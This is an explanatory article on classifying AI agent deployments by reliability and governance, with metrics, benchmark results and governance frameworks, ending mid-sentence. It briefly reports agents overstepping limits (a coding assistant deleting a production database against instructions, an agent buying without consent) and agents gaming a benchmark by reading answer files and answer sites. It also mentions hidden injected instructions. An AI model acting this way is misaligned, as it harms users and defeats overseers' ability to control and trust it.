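# Classifying AI agent deployments by reliability and governance, and how each combination fails

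## What is being classified, and why by reliability and governance?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or code. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, triage email and carry out routine office work. Whether an agent does damage depends heavily on its reliability and governance. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent behaves, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Governance covers who owns the agent, what it is permitted to do, how it is monitored, which actions need approval, and who can stop it or undo its actions, counting only controls that work in practice. Rating a deployment high or low on each gives four combinations, which tend to fail in different ways.

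Agents are still much rarer than AI in general. *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but agent deployment was below 10% in nearly all business functions. The agents in use have meanwhile gained more power to change things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that modify something, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. The estimate is based on downloads, not on how often agents called the tools.

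### The agent and its deployment

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, cites a February 2026 OECD report that found around ten. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, instead describes features that agents share, namely some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, toward a goal that a user has set. By this description, a system that looks up an address, drafts a letter, sends it and deals with the reply is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not.

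*Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Its example is an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again, a step nobody scripted. This freedom makes agents useful for untidy work but hard to test for every situation they will meet.

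Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the general ability. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense above a hundred dollars. Tools are the applications the agent can use, and the environment is the place where it runs, including the files and systems it can reach. A fault in any one part can make the whole agent fail, so a well-trained model can still do harm through a carelessly written harness or an overly permissive tool.

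A deployment is one agent as it runs in one organisation, consisting of the model, the software around it, its tools, permissions, setting and owner. We classify deployments because most of the risk can't be determined from the model alone. Suppose a company puts the same model in two places. In a test environment, with read-only access to made-up customer records, its worst mistake is a wrong answer on a developer's screen. With production credentials, which let it write to the live database, the same mistake can delete real customers' accounts, even though the model's benchmark scores are identical in both places.

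Stein argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. Agents in production have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and Stein attributes these incidents to tools that allowed irreversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, treats an agent's privileges as directly determining how much risk it can introduce. IMDA distinguishes between agents confined to a sandbox (an isolated space that cannot affect other systems), agents that reach internal systems, and agents that reach external ones. It also distinguishes reading from writing. Agents that operate a whole computer and browser have an especially wide reach because they can do anything a person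 could do at the same machine.

The model still matters because many deployments run on the same few models, and a fault in one could appear at once in every agent built on it, as Stein points out. Organisations therefore have reason to track which models they depend on, but a model's test results are no substitute for checking what each deployment can access.

A deployment's classification can go out of date. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes "authority creep" in financial services, where a firm installs an agent to support human decisions, then gradually relaxes the confirmation requirements. The agent ends up with the authority of a high-risk system, though no single step looked like a decision to grant it, and the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot.

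Part of what changes in such cases is autonomy, meaning how much an agent does without a person approving each action. IMDA sets out four arrangements:

- The agent proposes and a person directs and approves every step.
- The agent and a person work together, with approval at significant steps such as writing to a database.
- The agent works alone except at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount.
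- The agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions afterwards.

Autonomy differs from authority, the range of things an agent has permission to do. In his World Economic Forum article *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Benjamin Larsen contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and little authority, with a personal digital assistant that can read sensitive data on several platforms and act on its user's behalf. Larsen treats both autonomy and authority as design choices rather than inherent properties of a system. Usage data support this for autonomy, because the same product ran more autonomously for some users than for others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that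 the share rose above 40% among users with about 750 sessions.

### Why reliability and governance are separate

The working distinction is that reliability belongs to the agent's behaviour and governance belongs to the arrangements around it.

Engineers have long defined reliability as a system's ability to perform its required functions under stated conditions for a specified period. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, start from this definition and extend it to AI agents. A conventional machine's required function is predictable and bounded, but an agent's includes reasoning, planning and adapting in open-ended surroundings, which makes the "stated conditions" much harder to specify.

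*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes reliability measurable by borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It divides reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes when a tool times out or a customer phrases a request differently. Predictability is whether its stated confidence tracks its actual success. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how severe the consequences are when the agent breaks a constraint.

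All four are distinct from capability. A highly capable agent can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be very reliable within a narrow task. An average success rate doesn't show this difference. Suppose two agents each get 90% of cases right. If the first always fails on orders in foreign currency, the company can send those orders to staff and let the agent handle the rest. If the second fails on a random tenth of all cases, no simple rule can pick out which ones to send to staff.

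Governance has more parts, most of them ordinary. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, lists a minimal set, including a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, a permission model, an audit trail, escalation rules, an incident process and a kill switch. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) organises its companion report on agents around ten principles, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight.

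The words "work in practice" matter in the definition of governance because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A runtime control, which is a limit that software enforces while the agent runs, would have worked whether or not the agent complied.

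Oversight is the part of governance in which people or monitoring systems watch an agent and can intervene. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says it depends on a reviewer who can keep up with the pace and volume of the agent's decisions and understand them. Oversight doesn't have to mean approving every action. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, who approve fewer steps, interrupt it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have replaced some approvals with interruptions, although the interruption rate doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

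Reliability and governance are sometimes hard to tell apart. An agent's refusal to make a suspicious payment counts as reliability, while the payment system's rejection of the same payment counts as governance. The customer sees no difference, but the payment system's check still works if the model is replaced or an attacker persuades the agent to pay. Both properties are also involved when an agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic counts such stops as a kind of oversight. Under the working distinction, knowing when to stop is part of the agent's reliability, and having someone available to answer is part of its governance.

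### The refund agent and the four combinations

For example, a retailer might run an agent that handles 1,000 customer refund requests a day, averaging $50 each. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks the refund policy. Then it pays, declines or passes the case to an employee. Its tools let it read the order database, issue payments and send emails.

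Suppose first that the agent decides 995 of the 1,000 requests correctly and treats like cases alike. It pays through a credential shared with other programs, and there is no upper limit on a payment. The engineer who set it up has left, and nobody reads the logs. This agent is reliable but poorly governed. Its five daily errors go unnoticed, and five hundred might too if something caused it to make that many.

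Now suppose the agent gets 150 of the 1,000 wrong and sometimes reverses itself when a customer rewords the complaint. It can only propose refunds, and an employee must approve each one. The payment system rejects any refund above the price of the order, and a named manager can switch the agent off. This agent is unreliable but well governed. Few of its errors reach customers, but the retailer pays employees to check all of the agent's work.

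| | Weak governance | Strong governance |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliability** | Errors are rare, but little stands in their way when they come. | Errors are rare and controls stop most of them; the remainder is hard to foresee. |
| **Low reliability** | Errors are frequent and reach customers and live systems. | Errors are frequent but mostly contained, at a cost in time and staff. |

The grid is a way to organise evidence, not an established standard. Published schemes for sorting agents often use other axes. Larsen, for instance, describes an agent profile with seven dimensions, including function, predictability, autonomy and authority. Both axes of the grid are continuous, so the boundary between "low" and "high" does not mark any distinct change. Governance also has several parts, and a deployment can be strong in one and weak in another, for example by having excellent logs but no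 kill switch.

Some arithmetic shows why it is worth keeping two axes. Let *e* be the share of requests the refund agent gets wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that controls catch before they do harm. The number of harmful errors each day is then

1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*).

With *e* at 10% and no controls, 100 errors a day get through. Cutting *e* to 1% reduces that to 10, as does keeping *e* at 10% and adding controls that catch 90% of the errors. Doing both reduces it to 1. The two middle cases have the same number of harmful errors but need different fixes. The retailer with the 1% error rate and no controls needs an owner and a payment limit, while the one with the 10% error rate and controls needs a better agent.

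The formula assumes that errors are about the same size and arrive one at a time. This assumption fails in the worst cases, such as a fault that refunds every order of the past year in an afternoon. For a related reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a reassuring average.

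How much a position in the grid matters depends on stakes and autonomy. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It lists access to sensitive data and hard-to-reverse actions among the factors that raise impact, and autonomy and task complexity among those that raise likelihood. An agent that summarises internal meetings can be in the worst cell of the grid and cause little more than annoyance. If the refund agent settled insurance claims of $50,000 instead, its position would stay the same, but each wrong payment would cost a thousand times as much.

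Most agent activity so far seems to be low-risk. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Actions that combined high risk with high autonomy were rare but did occur. A model made these classifications, and the traffic came from one provider. The figures also count single actions rather than deployments, so a small number of dangerous deployments could easily go unnoticed.

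The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent would be a borderline case under that advice because each payment is small but it reads customer records and can move money.

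## How is an agent's reliability measured?

Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. A company can't tell from that figure whether the agent will warn of a failure or how much damage the failure will do. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan introducing their research at Princeton University, distinguishes accuracy, which is about how often an agent fails, from reliability, which is about how it fails.

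An agent's overall score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, gave each model five attempts at every task. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of any model, varying by about 0.4 points between runs. It was also the least consistent model on individual tasks, where its scores had a standard deviation of 16.9 points. These variations cancelled out across the benchmark, but they would still affect a user who needs one particular task done.

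The Princeton scheme measures the four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) instead uses three dimensions: repeated runs, altered tasks and infrastructure failures.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency is the simplest of the twelve metrics. The tester runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of attempts that succeed. The score for the task is

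(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 0 if the attempts split evenly.

Suppose a retailer tests two refund agents on three cases: a damaged item, a late delivery and an order paid for in foreign currency. Each agent tries each case five times.

| | Damaged item | Late delivery | Foreign currency | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
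|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 80% | 0.47 |
| **Agent B** | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 0.68 |

Agent A's score is the average of 1, 0.36 and 0.04, and Agent B's is the average of 1, 1 and 0.04. Agent B fails only on foreign-currency orders, while Agent A is unreliable on two of the three cases.

At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can range from 0.36, if the agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, to 1, if it always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. The range narrows as accuracy rises, and at 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96.

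The Princeton group's first version of this formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, which would have put the two refund agents at 0.33 and 0.67. Outside readers found the mistake, and the group's online record of results, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. Figures from before the correction, including the 30% to 75% range in the group's post, are not comparable with later ones. The corrected formula describes only the observed attempts and doesn't estimate the agent's long-run behaviour. It therefore gives somewhat high scores in small samples. An agent that succeeded or failed at random would average 0.2 over five attempts instead of zero.

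An agent can score high on consistency while failing most of its tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed 20.5% of tasks on τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk, but had an outcome consistency of 0.761, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its consistency was high because it mostly failed the same tasks every time.

Another metric, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But if an agent always solves 90% of its tasks and always fails the rest, its accuracy is also 90%, and its pass^k stays at 90% however large *k* becomes.

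Testers can estimate pass^k from a single series of attempts at each task. *WRIT* (2026), which adopts the metric from the 2024 τ-bench paper by Yao and colleagues, gives the standard method. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the fraction of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. Agent A succeeded on four of its five late-delivery attempts. Four of the ten possible sets of three attempts contain only successes, so its pass^3 on that case is 0.4. Averaged over the three cases, pass^3 is 0.50 for Agent A and 0.67 for Agent B.

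The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but a customer waiting for a refund gets only one attempt. Both refund agents have a pass@5 of 100%, since each solved every case at least once, but their pass^5 scores are 33% and 67%. Real systems' scores on *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3.

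The remaining consistency metrics concern how the agent works. Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions across runs. The distributional version measures whether the agent takes the same types of action in the same proportions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The sequential version compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, the refund agent might read the message, look up the order, check the policy and pay on one run, but check the policy before looking up the order on another. The actions are the same, so the distributional score is 1. Matching the order takes two substitutions in a sequence of four actions, so the sequential score is 0.5. An auditor who has to reconstruct what happened may care about the difference in order even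 when both customers got the right refund.

Resource consistency measures how much an agent's cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. For each of these, the standard deviation is divided by the average. The score is e^(−x), where x is the mean of the resulting fractions, so a mean variation of 20% gives a score of about 0.82.

### Robustness

Each of the three robustness metrics is an agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the refund agent gets 80% of cases right normally and 72% when customers phrase their requests differently, its prompt robustness is 0.9. Fault robustness covers tools that time out or return errors. Environment robustness covers harmless changes of format, such as a renamed database field or a time written as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00".

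These scores are ratios, so they don't reflect how well the agent did to begin with. An agent that solves 20% of tasks in both conditions scores 1. Claude 3 Haiku's average robustness score was 0.98.

### Predictability

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to use if it can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. More sophisticated methods use a model's internal probabilities, but companies that rent commercial models usually can't see them.

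Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. If an agent is 80% confident in each of a group of answers, about 80% of them should be right. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose a refund agent gets 80% of cases right and reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but the ratings don't help decide which cases an employee should check, because every case gets the same rating.

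The Brier score combines the two. For each task, the tester takes the difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and squares it. The score is 1 minus the average of these squares. Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as the overall measure of predictability. Above 50% accuracy, however, a more accurate agent can get a better score without being better at recognising its own mistakes. The refund agent that always reports 80% confidence would score 0.84, although its confidence carries no information about individual cases. An agent that was 60% accurate and always reported 60% confidence would score 0.76.

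### Safety and the overall score

The two safety metrics separate how often an agent breaks a rule from how bad the consequences are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. To measure harm severity, the researchers weight the worst violation in each offending task at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, average the weights and subtract the result from 1. The combined safety score is

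1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score).

The subtracted part is the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, a standard formula for risk.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, where an average can hide rare disasters. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a compliance of 0.936 and a harm severity score of 0.400, which combine to a safety score of 0.962. The violations therefore had an average weight of 0.6, which is possible only if at least one was of high severity. Yet including safety as a fourth equal part would have raised the model's overall score from 0.89 to 0.90. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so a decline in safety counts against an agent whatever its other scores.

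The overall score should arguably be dropped. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton metrics but keeps them separate, and calls for setting minimum results on them before testing begins. An overall score is of little use to a bank choosing an agent to make payments, because the agent's steady costs can offset its unsteady decisions in the score.

### What the Princeton experiment found

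Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions for a general assistant require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

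The protocol called for five runs of each task, with randomness in the model's output turned off where the provider allowed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. It also judged the agents' compliance and the severity of their errors. In separate runs, the researchers injected faults into tool calls and changed data formats.

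The team also had to stop agents from finding the answers to GAIA. A file the agent could read contained the correct answer, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The final results come from a version that blocks all three.

The table shows the Princeton tracker's lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks. It also shows, beside them, the τ-bench scores of GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

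| Metric | Range, 15 agents | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy* | 16.7–80.0% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55–0.87 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Trajectory, types of action | 0.77–0.90 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Trajectory, order of actions | 0.58–0.78 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68–0.81 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81–1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
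| Environment robustness | 0.82–1.00 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76–0.96 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.36–0.93 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.54–0.75 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.43–0.84 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.67–0.99 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm severity score | 0.39–0.88 | 0.375 | 0.400 |

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. GPT-5.5's overall reliability was 0.89 on τ-bench, up from GPT-5.2's 0.81, but only 0.79 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent*. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for an agent to behave consistently, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

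**Consistency** was a persistent weakness. GPT-5.5 was 19 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.2 on τ-bench, but its outcome consistency rose by only 0.034. The scores fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks rather than five, since 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that figure. If so, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 tasks and GPT-5.2 did so on 20. A difference of one task is too small to support a conclusion about these two models, but the modest consistency scores across all 15 agents are better evidence of a general problem.

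The agents were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating them in the same order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more from one run to the next.

**Robustness** looked much better, at least against technical faults. Twelve of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or higher for fault robustness (coping with failing tools), but only two did so for prompt robustness (coping with a customer who writes casually).

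The fault test was fairly gentle, however. The software introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls but, according to the published pseudocode, retried each faulty call up to three times before the agent saw an error. The successive retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to handle. The high scores show that agents cope with occasional faults, but are little evidence of how they would handle a long outage. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests omit many of the changes agents meet in practice, such as a new version of a company's software interface.

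**Predictability** improved in one respect, as newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Anthropic's Claude models were especially well calibrated. But many agents' confidence still didn't distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones. In the tracker's results for Google (Princeton's *Provider*), accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Calibration also rose, from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to recognise.

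GPT-5.5's Brier score of 0.844 on τ-bench also looks less impressive given its accuracy of 79.5%, because it would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence on every task. Its discrimination was well above chance, so its confidence ratings carried some information, but imperfect calibration cancelled out most of the benefit.

**Safety** improved substantially. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench attempts, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

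### Results from newer models

The models in the Princeton experiment predate the strongest ones of late 2026. More recent studies test several of these newer models, but mostly for consistency and not for the other three dimensions.

The largest of these studies, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), ran 507 business tasks 20 times with each model. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20, the estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on accuracy, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If GPT-6 Astra had an independent 58% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks that it solves nearly every time.

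These results partly contradict the Princeton finding. On the same 507 tasks, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 46.28% and a pass^20 of 11.75%. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 12 points higher and its pass^20 was four times as high, so consistent success improved much faster than accuracy on this benchmark. The improvement isn't general, because GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^20 was only 22.00% and Kimi-K3's was lower, but it shows that low consistency is not a fixed property of language models.

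*ExpertCrowd-SWE* found a similar contrast between two leading models in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice for a team that can check several attempts and discard the bad ones, and GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for a team that will use the first result.

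Repeating a task doesn't always help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. In a group of tasks labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the same failures recurred across attempts. If a company ran an unreliable agent three times on such tasks and took a majority vote, it would get the same wrong answer with more apparent support.

### Objections to the measure

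Unless both are nearly perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can need very different handling, as the two refund agents do. A perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time, so one objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will improve as accuracy does. In an appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder benchmarks as models improve.

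In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictable errors would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. For a refund agent with 1,000 requests a day, that means between one error a day and one every hundred days. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this range. They reject a straight-line projection of their own data, which would bring agents to full reliability in about three years, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

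The reply is convincing for agents at 60% or 80% accuracy, where the scores leave much undecided. It is weaker for an agent that already gets 99% right on a narrow task. Outcome consistency must then be high, so safety matters most, because the remaining question is mostly how bad the rare errors are.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that produced the same ideas every day would score well on consistency but be of little use. An agent that always follows the same steps may also be worse at getting around an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users of the scheme can reweight or leave out any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. The retailer, for example, needs two customers with identical complaints to get the same refund, but may not care whether the agent checked the policy or the order first, so it could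 keep outcome consistency and drop trajectory consistency. That is reasonable, but it means an overall score has no fixed meaning across deployments.

The evidence is also limited in places. Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are far too few to detect a failure that occurs once in ten thousand cases. The researchers used one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, and a different scaffold might have given different results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for separating variation between attempts at one task from differences between tasks and from uncertainty in the final estimate. By that standard, small differences between agents in the Princeton table deserve little weight.

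Using GPT-4o as a judge adds errors to only the two safety metrics, so the finding about overall reliability doesn't depend on its judgments. GPT-4o's paraphrases matter more for that finding, because a paraphrase that accidentally changed a task's meaning would make a robust agent look fragile.

Rabanser and colleagues list most of these weaknesses and call their framework a starting point. They note that turning off randomness may have made agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, which reduces the risk that they picked metrics to suit their conclusion. Their wider claim, that the metrics could have given early warning of known incidents, is harder to assess. They point out, for example, that compliance tests look for purchases made without the user's consent, such as one by OpenAI's Operator agent. But they matched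 tests to incidents in hindsight, and it is still unknown whether good scores predict fewer failures in real deployments.

The metrics also don't measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, such as the probability that a refund agent will run for a month without a serious error. Calculating that probability requires an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of requests and stable operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these yet exists for agents in general. A company with a narrow task and good records could come closer to calculating it by testing the agent on its own cases.

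The Princeton tests cover ordinary variation and accidental faults, not deliberate attacks, so an agent with excellent scores might still obey instructions that a fraudster had hidden in a refund request. The tests also do not establish what goal an agent is pursuing. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user never intended. Some definitions of reliability include the outside controls that contain a failure, but the twelve metrics describe only the agent's own behaviour.

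## How can one tell whether an agent is well governed?

A company can write thorough rules for an agent without controlling it. The retailer's rules might require an employee to approve every refund and forbid refunds above the price of the order. If the employee clicks "approve" without reading, and the payment credential has no limit, the retailer governs its agent only on paper. Policies, job titles, risk assessments and certificates are evidence of governance on paper. To find out whether governance works in practice, someone has to check what the agent's credentials permit, what the software blocks and how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

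Good performance can weaken an agent's governance by encouraging authority creep. The Responsible AI Institute's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes firms that relaxed the confirmation requirements for payment agents because the agents were reliable. The account is based on conversations with banks and payment networks, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### What organisation-wide frameworks leave open

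Companies often show that they manage AI responsibly by following a framework that covers the whole organisation. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and accredited auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and requires high-risk systems to keep logs, allow human oversight and be robust, among other things.

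According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act do not establish whether a particular agent is under control. The NIST framework has no metric or threshold for reliability, and no concept of an agent's autonomy, actions or operating domain. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any one agent. The AI Act requires human oversight but has no scale of autonomy, so it is unclear how much a person must do.

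The retailer could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its refund agent pays through a shared credential with no limit. An auditor can confirm without examining this agent that the retailer has a sound process for assigning owners and reviewing permissions. Maturity models, which grade how developed an organisation's practices are, have the same limitation.

The people making this criticism are proposing an alternative, but others have asked for something similar. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers told NIST about agent security. An agent-specific profile or overlay was among their most repeated requests. Anthropic and Microsoft also said that the US government's definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. NIST (2026) has since released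 a draft successor to its framework for public comment. The draft keeps the same four functions.

It is especially hard to tell whether a bank's agent is well governed. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter from a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, notes that US regulators left agentic AI out of their April 2026 model risk guidance. It also says that AI providers cite their own evaluations while each bank builds its own tests, so examiners have few comparable results.

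Organisation-wide frameworks are still useful for deciding which risks to accept. A bank might use one to rule that no agent may move money without approval. The bank then needs separate evidence that each agent follows the rule.

### What developers disclose about their agents

A company that buys an agent also depends on what the developer has tested and built in. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 entries in all, and found nothing for 135 of them. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23 agents.

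Most safety reports covered the underlying model, not the agent built on it. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards, which are developers' reports on a system's tests and risks: Claude Code, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Agent. Buyers of the other agents would have to guess how the model's results apply to an agent with tools, memory and permissions.

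Information about controls was also uneven. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four ran autonomously with no documented way to do so, and some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. Nine agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. For twelve agents, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

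Developers of business platforms tended to offer security certificates in place of tests of the agent. HubSpot's Breeze Agents, for example, had several compliance certifications, and an outside firm had run a penetration test on them, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Such certificates can reassure a buyer about data security, but they give little indication of what the agent will do with a customer's account.

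The Index measures disclosure, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. Products have also changed since the end of 2025. Even full disclosure wouldn't be enough, because a platform's developer can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model, so someone has to examine the agent as it runs in the customer's organisation.

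### The bounded claim

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a standard way to tell whether an agent is well governed. Mike Hsu, a former head of the US regulator of national banks, and five colleagues circulated it as a working draft in September 2026. Each Agent Reliability Profile describes one deployment. "Reliability" here includes the controls that contain an agent, so much of the profile concerns what this reference calls governance.

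Each Profile makes a bounded claim, which states the conditions under which the agent works reliably. For a deployment *D*, the scope of the claim is

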